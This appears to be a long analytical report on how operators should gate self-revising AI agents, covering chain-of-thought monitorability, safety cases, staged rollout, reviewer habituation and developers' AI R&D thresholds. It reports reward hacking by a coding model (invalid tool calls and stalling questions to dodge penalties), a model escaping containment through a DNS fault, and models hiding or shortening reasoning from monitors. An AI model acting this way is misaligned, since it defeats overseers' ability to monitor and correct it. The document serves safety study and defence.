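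A good argument for starting there is that people who can see what a system is doing can correct their other mistakes as they go, including mistakes about what it can write to. A list of permissions, by contrast, may be out of date within a week. But the essay doesn't yet provide a usable gate. Constantin notes that it leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that developers keep to it, and what would happen if one didn't.

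OpenAI favours perplexity as a measure of capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree not to pass common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The Vanguard USA gives his figures for the logarithm of perplexity, which OpenAI measured on unpublished text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70.

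If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the score is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token of a text with $N$ tokens. A score of 0.99 then corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 per cent for the correct token, and 0.76 to about 47 per cent.

Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and that developers use different test data. A larger problem for self-editing agents is that a limit based on perplexity would miss any ability an agent gains by rewriting its harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, got much better at software problems while its underlying model, and therefore the model's perplexity, stayed the same.

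### The dispute over monitorability

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Much of this monitoring has relied on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

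Pachocki argued in an essay on 6 September 2026 that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) reports three reasons. Models increasingly interact with people, software tools and other AI systems, so one model's reasoning covers less of what matters. OpenAI's tests indicate that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Models can also do more and more without writing any reasoning down.

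Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* cites a report by The Information that a new technique for improving OpenAI's latest model may also have made its thoughts less transparent. OpenAI disputes the report. It accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but denies that it intended this or that the model's thinking has moved into a hidden layer. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, called the lack of insight into models' reasoning "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face".

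Both accounts imply that monitors have less written reasoning to read. If one technique caused this, developers could stop using it, but if models need to write less as they become more capable, the problem will grow. Pachocki expects monitoring to keep getting harder.

This doesn't refute a rule that stops development when monitoring fails, because such a rule should stop more development as monitoring gets worse. But it does mean that a pass for one model may not hold for the next. In a self-revising agent, monitorability could even change overnight. If the shop's agent adds "keep your reasoning brief" to its instructions to save money, it removes some of the text that the monitor reads. The shop therefore has to know whether the agent can change its own monitorability, which depends on its write access.

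Monitoring includes more than written reasoning. OpenAI's system uses probes of a model's internal activity and has other models review its tool use. When a revision changes a text file, a program outside the agent can compare the old and new versions to detect the change, even if the comparison doesn't show how the agent will behave. Retrained weights are harder to check because a list of changed numbers means little to a reader.

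Other safety findings depend on detection, as an outside assessment of OpenAI's models shows. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a four-month project by Apollo Research, one of four independent assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether tough tests can provoke this, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Detectability comes last in Apollo's list, but a finding that models made no attempts is weak unless Apollo can also show that someone would have detected them.

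### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, includes monitoring as one of several requirements. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult to match.

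*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment, but OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to training. OpenAI's training guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*), so they wouldn't settle whether a deployed agent may revise itself.

The guidelines have three parts, and the part on technical safeguards has three layers.

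- **Alignment training** aims to prevent bad behaviour from developing. Developers review training data by hand and with AI agents, repair tasks that models can cheat on, and adjust graders to penalise cheating. They track whether models recognise tests, with set levels that block further progress. Automated graders don't see the chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach models to hide things there.
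- **Containment** limits what a model can reach. Developers repeatedly attack their own isolated environments, using versions of the models in training, and also test every service that a model could touch, such as a stored copy of the internet. They keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.
- **Monitoring** should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour while a run is under way. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

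The second part concerns operations. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone other than the safety case's author must look for flaws in it and write a dissent, and that the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Those who lead the training answer for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them. A new problem that might invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

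The third part covers investigations of serious misalignment incidents. Researchers look for the cause by running experiments that remove or resample parts of the training. Staff receive regular updates and can request the original transcripts. The company informs affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings and planned improvements after the investigation.

These guidelines address write access, noticing changes and undoing them as parts of one case, not in sequence. That is reasonable for a single decision about a training run, where every part has to be ready before the run starts. A sequence is more useful to an operator with limited time, who can stop at the first "no-go" and skip the remaining tests.

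Even the full list could miss something. thezvi worries about listing risks one at a time and doubts that the whole list would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. Counting blocked attempts would help at an enabling gate, because an agent's attempt to edit the evaluator is strong evidence of what it would do if the safeguard failed.

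OpenAI also shifts its emphasis from containment and monitoring during training, when it knows less about a model's alignment, to alignment and system controls in deployment. This suggests that no single order suits every stage. But a deployed agent that rewrites itself is partly back in training, because evidence about its alignment may no longer apply after a revision, so the case for securing containment and monitoring first applies again.

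### Whether a capability screen should come first

Many developers' policies start with what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the model evaluation organisation METR, describes policies that call for testing a model's full capabilities and set conditions for halting work if safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows this pattern and includes AI self-improvement among the capabilities OpenAI tracks. In 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules.

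A capability screen can save a lot of work. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models aren't yet at the forefront, starts with low-cost tests and adds measures at higher levels of capability. Suppose an operator has 50 features to review, and each takes one day to screen and 20 to review fully. If the screen clears 90 per cent of the features, the work falls from 1,000 days to 150. Monitoring also requires extra computing, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts at 20 per cent during development.

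Screening for capability first makes sense for catastrophic risks, because a model that can't help build a weapon won't do so no matter which files it can edit. But the shop's agent would pass that screen, even though it can lose its refund limit without being especially capable. The screen also measures the agent before the agent has revised itself. For self-revision, a check of write access is a better first screen, and it often takes little work. If no later run loads what the agent writes, the shop doesn't need an enabling gate. If the agent can edit its own tests, the shop can leave the other safety questions until it has removed that access.

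### Write access that nobody listed

An operator can never be sure it has listed everything a system can write to. OpenAI aims to train frontier models without live internet access, but the September model still found a way out through a DNS fault. Some routes don't involve a fault. The shop's agent might write an email that a customer quotes in a complaint, and the agent might then save that complaint as a past case. No permission list would show that the agent can write to its own memory this way.

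Tests can't prove that the list is complete either. If 300 attempts to break a lock all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent per attempt, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an agent that made one attempt a night would have about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding within a year.

This objection is correct, but it's also a reason to ask about write access early. The shop can block all writing by default and list the few places where the agent may write, so it doesn't need to list everything the agent can't change. It can also keep the evaluator, the records and the gate on a separate system whose credentials the agent never has. It should still expect to miss something, so it also needs monitoring and rollback. In September, monitoring caught what containment had missed, but only because the model hadn't disabled the monitor.

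### Why one pass is not enough

The answer to one question can also change the answer to another. An agent that learns to write scripts may gain access to files it couldn't edit before. A new monitor is another component that the agent might be able to alter. Pu and colleagues warn that a change to the procedure that makes revisions can invalidate earlier checks. An operator who goes through the six questions only once could soon be relying on outdated answers.

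The order still helps, because it shows where to start again. The operator goes back to the earliest question whose answer may have changed and repeats everything after it. If the shop gives its agent a tool that runs code, it starts from the question about write access. If the shop only moves the agent to a cheaper model with the same permissions, it can start from the question about noticing, because the new model may write out less of its reasoning.

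Taken literally, this could require a new review every night, since any rewrite might change something. The shop can avoid that by setting conditions under which the earlier answers still hold, such as which files the agent may edit, how long they may be and which model it uses. The acceptance gate handles revisions within those conditions, and any change outside them reopens the enabling gate.

### A memory-only assistant

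Suppose a company wants its office assistant to remember things between conversations. The assistant can save short notes about users and projects, but it can't edit its instructions, tools or permissions.

The company first checks that the assistant can write only notes. A note shouldn't be able to change a permission or count as somebody's approval, and the assistant shouldn't be able to erase the record of its edits. If that holds, users can easily tell when a note has changed, because they can see a list of notes and their history. A change in behaviour is harder to notice, since many individually harmless notes can together make an agent refuse less. To undo a bad note, the company has to delete it and any summary that drew on it.

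The main risk is that the assistant's safeguards will weaken as its memory fills. The company should fill the memory with several months' worth of realistic notes before running its refusal tests, because an empty memory would give a misleadingly good result. The assistant will probably gain only modest new abilities, though it might save a way around a restriction and reuse it. The memory feature saves users time because they don't have to repeat themselves. If the assistant still refuses what it should, the company can reasonably enable the feature, with a cap on the number of notes and a date for repeating the tests. A capability screen alone would probably have cleared the assistant without testing it with a full memory.

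### A coding agent that edits its own harness

A coding agent that may edit its whole harness fails the first question, because the harness includes its permissions and control code. The tests and logs are often in the same workspace. The decision is "no-go" however well the agent programs, and the operator doesn't need to pay for a long trial yet.

The operator can, however, split the harness and ask the question again. To do this, the operator moves the tests, the log writer, the permission settings and the gate out of the agent's reach, and leaves the agent with its working instructions, search tools and scripts for routine tasks. The operator then tries to change the locked parts from inside the agent's environment.

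If those attempts fail, the operator tests whether people would notice a bad revision. Code changes are easy to display, but an agent can make more of them than anyone can read. In an analysis of the Hugging Face incident cited by Axios, a researcher said people can't realistically monitor AI agents without using more AI. The operator could have a separate model flag changes for human review and plant some bad changes to measure how many go undetected. The operator should also rehearse undoing a revision, which may take more than restoring files because the agent may have installed packages or sent code to other systems.

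The operator can then use the trial of many revisions to answer the questions about safeguards and abilities together. Ability tests matter more here than for the memory-only assistant, because a better harness can make the same model much more capable. If the developer measured the model against a capability threshold using a weaker harness, the result may no longer apply. Finally, the operator compares the agent with an unrevised copy on new tasks and counts the cost of monitoring and review. If most of the gain comes from better search tools, the operator can let the agent revise those tools and keep the rest of the harness locked.

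## Stages from proposing a revision to applying it unaided

The best evidence about a self-revision feature is the revisions it produces, so an operator has to run it before knowing whether it is safe. Enabling it in stages provides that evidence at lower risk. The system starts frozen. It then logs revisions that no run loads, and later proposes revisions for a person to apply. After that, it applies revisions automatically to a short list of components, and eventually to a longer one. The system has to pass an enabling gate before each new stage.

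The evidence on these stages comes from research papers, companies' accounts of their products, and studies of code review, not from developers' policies on AI that speeds up AI research.

### The five stages

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Signature | Limits | Trigger for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None, because every system starts here | None | The system saves no revisions | Does not apply |
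| Logged | Attempts to change locked components fail, and the operator has measured the frozen version | The agent's manager | No user meets a revised version | A later run loads a logged revision |
| Proposed | Long chains of logged revisions stay close to the frozen version on refusals and service | The decision owner for the stage, and a reviewer for each revision | Each revision serves a small share of users first | Reviewers miss too many planted bad revisions, or rollbacks become more frequent |
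| Short list | The acceptance gate rejects planted bad revisions, and staff have rehearsed a rollback | The decision owner, for each component on the list | Only listed components change, at a set pace | A score falls below the fixed baseline, or nobody answers an alert |
| Wide | The record from the short list is long enough to reveal the rare harms that matter | The decision owner and a second approver from outside the team | Evaluator, archive, permissions and refusal behaviour stay locked | As for the short list, plus any attempt to break a lock |

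The table combines several published schemes. In GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, automated workflows start by producing only reports, then preview proposed changes, then safely test the real write path ("shadow evaluation"), and finally change the live system directly. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. Promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, but the system demotes the agent automatically when quality drops. This asymmetry suits self-revision because an unnecessary promotion can harm users, which is worse than delaying some improvements.

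*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also widens authority for one class of actions at a time, so the shop's agent could revise its greeting automatically while its refund script stays frozen. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for network operations, puts self-improvement at the top of its scale, above acting without human involvement, but an operator can grant the two powers separately. The shop's agent already pays refunds unaided, which is a reason to be more careful about letting it rewrite its refund instructions.

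### What automatic revision requires

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, give a rule for when a revision may skip human approval. The operator must have kept the old version and measured how well the verifier (the program or model that approves revisions) agrees with a trusted reference. They score agreement as 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that always gives the same answer. If either condition is unmet or unmeasured, their platform at the company Uniphore blocks the revision and records what was missing. Under this rule, edits to prompts, tools and skills can be applied unattended, while changes to weights need a signature.

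Measuring the verifier matters because a broken one can appear to work. Before retraining a model, the platform uses a language model to score how varied the training data is. In the deployed setting, this judge was supposed to penalise data dominated by a few tasks, but it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data was, and reported no error. A simple test is to remove the property the judge is meant to measure and see whether the score changes.

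Wang and Qi also tested rollback on simulated airline customer service. Restoring a saved prompt returned the agent's behaviour to within the usual variation between runs. When the system had to write its own undo, the share of tasks with the original outcome stayed 16 percentage points below normal. While the revisions were live, they changed the outcome of 17 per cent of tasks beyond normal variation, for better or worse, and rollback can't reverse those outcomes. The experiments covered only prompt edits, so the verdicts on tools, skills and weights are based on the definitions. It also remains unclear how good a verifier has to be, because weaker ones picked worse revisions, but with 20 test tasks this could have been chance.

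In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) recommends testing an update on fresh data before trying it live on a few users, because a live trial can't repair a faulty comparison. Lonkar also recommends giving each mandatory check an owner and a set action for when it fails, but has not tried the scheme on a real agent.

### Gates written before the capability

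*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* describes a complete sequence of gates for Antaḥkaraṇa, a system built by the paper's author, Deepak Soni. The first version gives the number of gates as seven but names only six, G7 to G12, and the revised version gives the number as six.

| Gate | What the system gains | Claim that a test could disprove | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
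| G7 | Basic observability | Records are enough to reconstruct any past decision, and rollback takes under a second | Replay and rollback worked |
| G8 | Tool use under attack | Instructions planted by an attacker never cause a real action | The system blocked 432 of 432 attacks |
| G9 | Learning from feedback | Tuned thresholds beat the defaults and never loosen themselves | No missed detections or false alarms on three sets of cases |
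| G10 | Control of many agents | A supervisor can halt any agent within one cycle | No agent acted after a halt |
| G11 | Service to several organisations | None can read another's data, and tampering with records shows | Both held |
| G12 | A loop that proposes changes to its own policy | No action bypasses the checkpoint | No bypass in 291 states of a simplified model |

Soni calls this order "forced", because each gate makes the next capability safe to build. The argument is convincing for G7 and G10, since nobody should run a self-revising loop whose decisions they can't reconstruct or whose agents they can't stop. It is less convincing for G11, which an organization with a single agent doesn't need. G12 corresponds to the short-list stage, because the loop can change only policy rules, and the only changes it applies by itself are ones that tighten them.

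"Falsifiable" means that each gate tests a specific claim that a measurement could disprove, and that code rather than a reviewer decides the result. Soni writes the tests before the capability, for the same reason an operator sets a pass mark in advance. For each property the software proves, he also builds a deliberately broken model and requires the checker to find the fault, a kind of check that Uniphore's constant judge would have failed.

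The method also involves rechecking a fixed set of rules, the invariants, at every gate, so that a new capability can't undo an earlier guarantee unnoticed. One invariant is that every action goes through the same checkpoint. Soni continued this through six more releases, as the test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests, and the original rules held unchanged. The last release let the system improve its abilities as well as its policy. A small model's accuracy rose from 20 to 70 per cent, and the gate rejected a candidate that had only become more confident.

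These results are limited evidence of safety. Soni wrote the system, the gates and the tests, and calls the results "self-graded". Anyone who overlooks a danger while building a system will probably overlook it in the tests too. Blocking 432 of 432 attacks is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.7 per cent. The exhaustive proof leaves out the learned component that scores risk, where gradual drift would be most likely. An open contest for outside attackers and a months-long deployment were unfinished when the paper appeared. An operator can adopt the method without relying on the results.

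### A coding model that updates every few hours

In March 2026, the coding-software company Cursor published *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, in which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company continually updates its coding model, Composer, by training it on interactions with real users. This is the company's account of its own product.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version on its evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so several versions can go live in a day. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13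 per cent and delays fell by 10.3 per cent.

Composer found at least two ways to exploit its rewards. Cursor had discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't caught the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

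Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done. That holds only if users want what the operator wants, as when a programmer complains about a broken program. A customer who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to complain.

The post describes an acceptance gate but leaves out much that another operator would need. It doesn't specify how large a regression must be to count as "significant" or how many versions failed, and it reports no safety results. It also doesn't mention a human signature for each version, which Uniphore's platform would require for a change to weights. The pace of updates depends on quick feedback, which usually arrives within an hour for Composer. If a fault took 30 days to surface, a system that updated every five hours could have gone through another 144 versions by then.

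### Whether people approve by habit

The proposal stage depends on people reading revisions carefully, and there is good evidence that many don't. That evidence is about code changes and permission prompts rather than self-revisions, but the task is similar.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, while comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the rise, and the study had no direct measure of code quality. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which looks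 more like habit.

A high volume of changes has a similar effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that as AI increased the workload at one company, the share of code changes reviewed by at least one human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no trace of AI, but under 30 per cent of those from operators of agent fleets. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.38 per cent of 33,596 changes written by agents.

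The most direct test of human approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and, in one permission prompt per session, replaced the command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was using these figures to justify replacing the prompts. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so people may do better at work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

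These results make approval rates a poor reason for promotion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a practitioner's suggestion that an agent could be promoted once people approve about 95 per cent of its proposals unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports the figure. Claude Code would meet that threshold, since its users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. In *Autopilot in production*, Jiang (2026) quotes a customer of the software firm Decagon who accepts "almost 100%" of the changes its support agent proposes to itself. Decagon also reports that 85 per cent of accepted changes were still in place after 30 days. Neither Decagon figure measures how many bad changes were accepted.

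People seem to look harder at fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, though this may be partly because plans give them more to disagree with. An operator could therefore ask reviewers for one weekly decision, supported by examples of changed behaviour, instead of seven nightly ones. AWS advises making approval more demanding for riskier changes. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. Operators can test whether such steps work by planting bad revisions.

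### Harms too rare for a small trial

A trial on a few users can easily miss a rare harm. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one conversation in 5,000, a trial of 700 conversations has only a 13 per cent chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 15,000 conversations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes that a record too small to reveal the harm can't justify wider autonomy for an action, even if every outcome so far has been good.

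The objection is strongest for systems that revise themselves often. If the shop's agent serves 100 trial customers a day and rewrites its file every night, each version gets only 100 conversations before the next replaces it. The shop can slow the revisions, but it may still never get enough conversations.

Part of the answer is to look for rare cases instead of waiting for them. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends replaying recorded cases, and variants of them, before a revision reaches users. The shop could replay every past fraud attempt in an afternoon. But once the new version gives a different answer, the recorded customer's next message no longer fits, so the test shows the first changed reply, not how the conversation would have continued. Replay also can't test for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. For those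 cases, the shop has to limit the damage a mistake can do, for example by capping total refunds per day.

### The support agent's passage through the stages

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations a day. While frozen, it correctly refuses 297 of 300 test requests and pays 475 of 500 valid claims. The shop sets each pass mark before the test. All the figures are invented.

| Gate | Test | Pass mark | Result |
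|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen to logged | 200 attempts to change locked components with the agent's credentials | None succeeds | None succeeded |
| Logged to proposed | Three chains of 90 rewrites, each followed by the refusal and payment tests | At least 294 refusals and 465 payments per chain | Lowest results: 295 and 468 |
| Proposed to short list | Staff review 60 real rewrites and 20 planted bad ones | Staff reject at least 18 bad ones | Failed: staff rejected 9 |
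| The same, second attempt | 60 new rewrites and 20 new bad ones | Staff reject at least 18 bad ones | 18 |
| The same | 60 further bad rewrites go to the automatic acceptance gate | The gate rejects at least 57 | 58 |
| Short list to wide | Review of 15,000 conversations from 12 weekly revisions | No serious error | None found |

In the **logged** stage, the agent writes a new file every night, but customers still get replies based on the old one. To see how rewrites add up, the shop also feeds the agent 90 days of old cases in a sealed copy, where each rewrite builds on the last. An unchanged agent would fall below 294 refusals only about 3 per cent of the time, while one whose refusal rate had slipped to 95 per cent would do so more than 99 per cent of the time. However, customers rated only the frozen agent's replies, so this test can't show whether leniency would start to earn better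 ratings.

At the **Proposed** stage, a member of staff reads each rewrite, and an approved file is used for a tenth of customers before it is used for everyone. After two months, staff have approved 58 of the 60 real rewrites and nobody has complained. But they have approved 11 of the 20 planted ones, including a file that waived the photograph for any customer who sounded upset. The software kept the planted files from going live.

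This failure blocks the next stage, even though people will no longer approve each revision there, because the shop had planned to check its automatic gate against the staff's verdicts, which now look unreliable. The shop replaces the lists of changed lines it had shown reviewers with pairs of conversations in which the old and new files led to different outcomes. It also rotates the reviewing job every two weeks. In the second attempt, staff reject 18 of the 20 planted files, which is still consistent with a true rejection rate as low as 72 per cent. They were probably also more alert than usual, since a quarter of the files they saw were planted.

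At the short-list stage, the agent may change its greeting, explanations and search instructions without approval, but it can still only propose changes to refund rules. A new file takes effect once a week instead of every night, and starts with a tenth of customers. After 12 weeks, a model screens 15,000 conversations for serious errors, and staff read the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest.

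**Wide.** The service manager and a colleague from the finance team approve one addition, the script that looks up orders. In the fifth week, the agent pays only 458 of the 500 valid test claims, below the required 465. The software automatically restores the last version that staff approved and returns the script to the proposed stage. Staff find that the new script counted parcels lost in transit as delivered, so the agent had been turning away customers who were owed a refund. Finding and refunding those customers takes two days.

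## Frontier developers' thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish capability thresholds for deciding when a model has become so useful for AI research that the company needs stronger safeguards or has to stop. These are the main published gates on AI that improves AI, so an operator looking for a precedent will probably find them first. However, they are based on what a model can do or how fast a company is progressing, and they don't address whether a product should be allowed to rewrite its own memory, instructions or code.

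None of the three policies sets a gate for enabling a self-revision feature, and none of the companies appears to have published one elsewhere. The closest is a reporting duty in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which requires the company's regular risk reports to cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Letting an ordinary model rewrite a shop's refund policy every night falls far short of such research. The evidence below therefore comes from developers' policies, their disclosures and outside reviews of them, not from research on self-editing agents.

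### The thresholds

| Threshold | When the developer counts it as reached | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D (July 2026) | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase | Ambitious security projects, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, stronger attacks on its own safeguards, and externally reviewed risk reports |
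| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | A model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | OpenAI has a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
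| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | A safety case before release or large-scale internal deployment, and better protection of the weights |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | The same, with stricter protection of the weights |

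OpenAI's lines come from its 2025 Preparedness Framework, and their wording may change as the company rewrites its safety rules.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both test models before release. OpenAI has used proxies such as whether a model can reproduce code changes that OpenAI's engineers made. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a threshold. But no test of a single model can show that a company is progressing five times as fast as before. That requires comparing several generations of models and working out how much of the difference is due to AI.

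### What Anthropic counts as a doubling

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as making two years of progress at the baseline rate in a single year. In its example, a company triples both its computing power and its algorithmic efficiency in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two normal years would give an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), so a doubled pace means reaching 81-fold in one year.

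This is harder to reach than it may sound. Suppose AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power grows as before. The year then brings a 3 × 9 = 27-fold scaleup, and the overall pace is only

$$\frac{\ln 27}{\ln 9}=1.5$$

times the baseline. To reach 81 without faster growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic also warns against confusing a doubled pace with doubled productivity among researchers, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

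The new pace must be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to lead to greater acceleration. The definition still allows for early warning, because Anthropic can count a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed, and automation only has to be a plausible cause of much of the speedup.

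Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the pace of AI capabilities rather than researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown. For example, if a company would progress at half its usual pace without AI, and AI restores that pace, AI has doubled the company's progress but the company hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue at the same rate. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of a runaway loop, but a company could depend heavily on AI for its progress without reaching it. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

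### Anthropic's determinations in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The company added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

METR (2026) reviewed the risk report Anthropic published that month. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared later. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. It also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely.

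Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the published version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR also read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

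In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. The system card, a report released with Claude Opus 5.5 that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

Anthropic's position changed in November, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* describes two versions of Anthropic's filing with the American securities regulator. On 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach the threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the later version, in which Anthropic bases the determination on its overall rate of progress and "what we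 expect from future models", not on what it has observed from current models.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this by including expected progress. But a forecast about unreleased models is even harder for outsiders to check than a claim about a released one.

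Anthropic had already begun some of the work that the threshold calls for. It had launched its ambitious security projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October, almost three months early, it also finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards and comparing the results with those of outside testers who earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The comparison covered the filters that block help with biological weapons, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic could detect misbehaviour by models that do its research, which the planned logs are meant to do.

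### METR's estimate of the speed-up

On 5 November, METR published its own estimate. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 employees. They did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

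The main public evidence is an index that combines each model's results on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, one useful date was the day most employees could first use them, because an internal model can speed up research months before its public release, or without ever being released. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data included three internal models that were better than any released one.

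The result depends heavily on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report several of the figures below.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's own assessment in September |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Anthropic's index, without the newest unreleased models |
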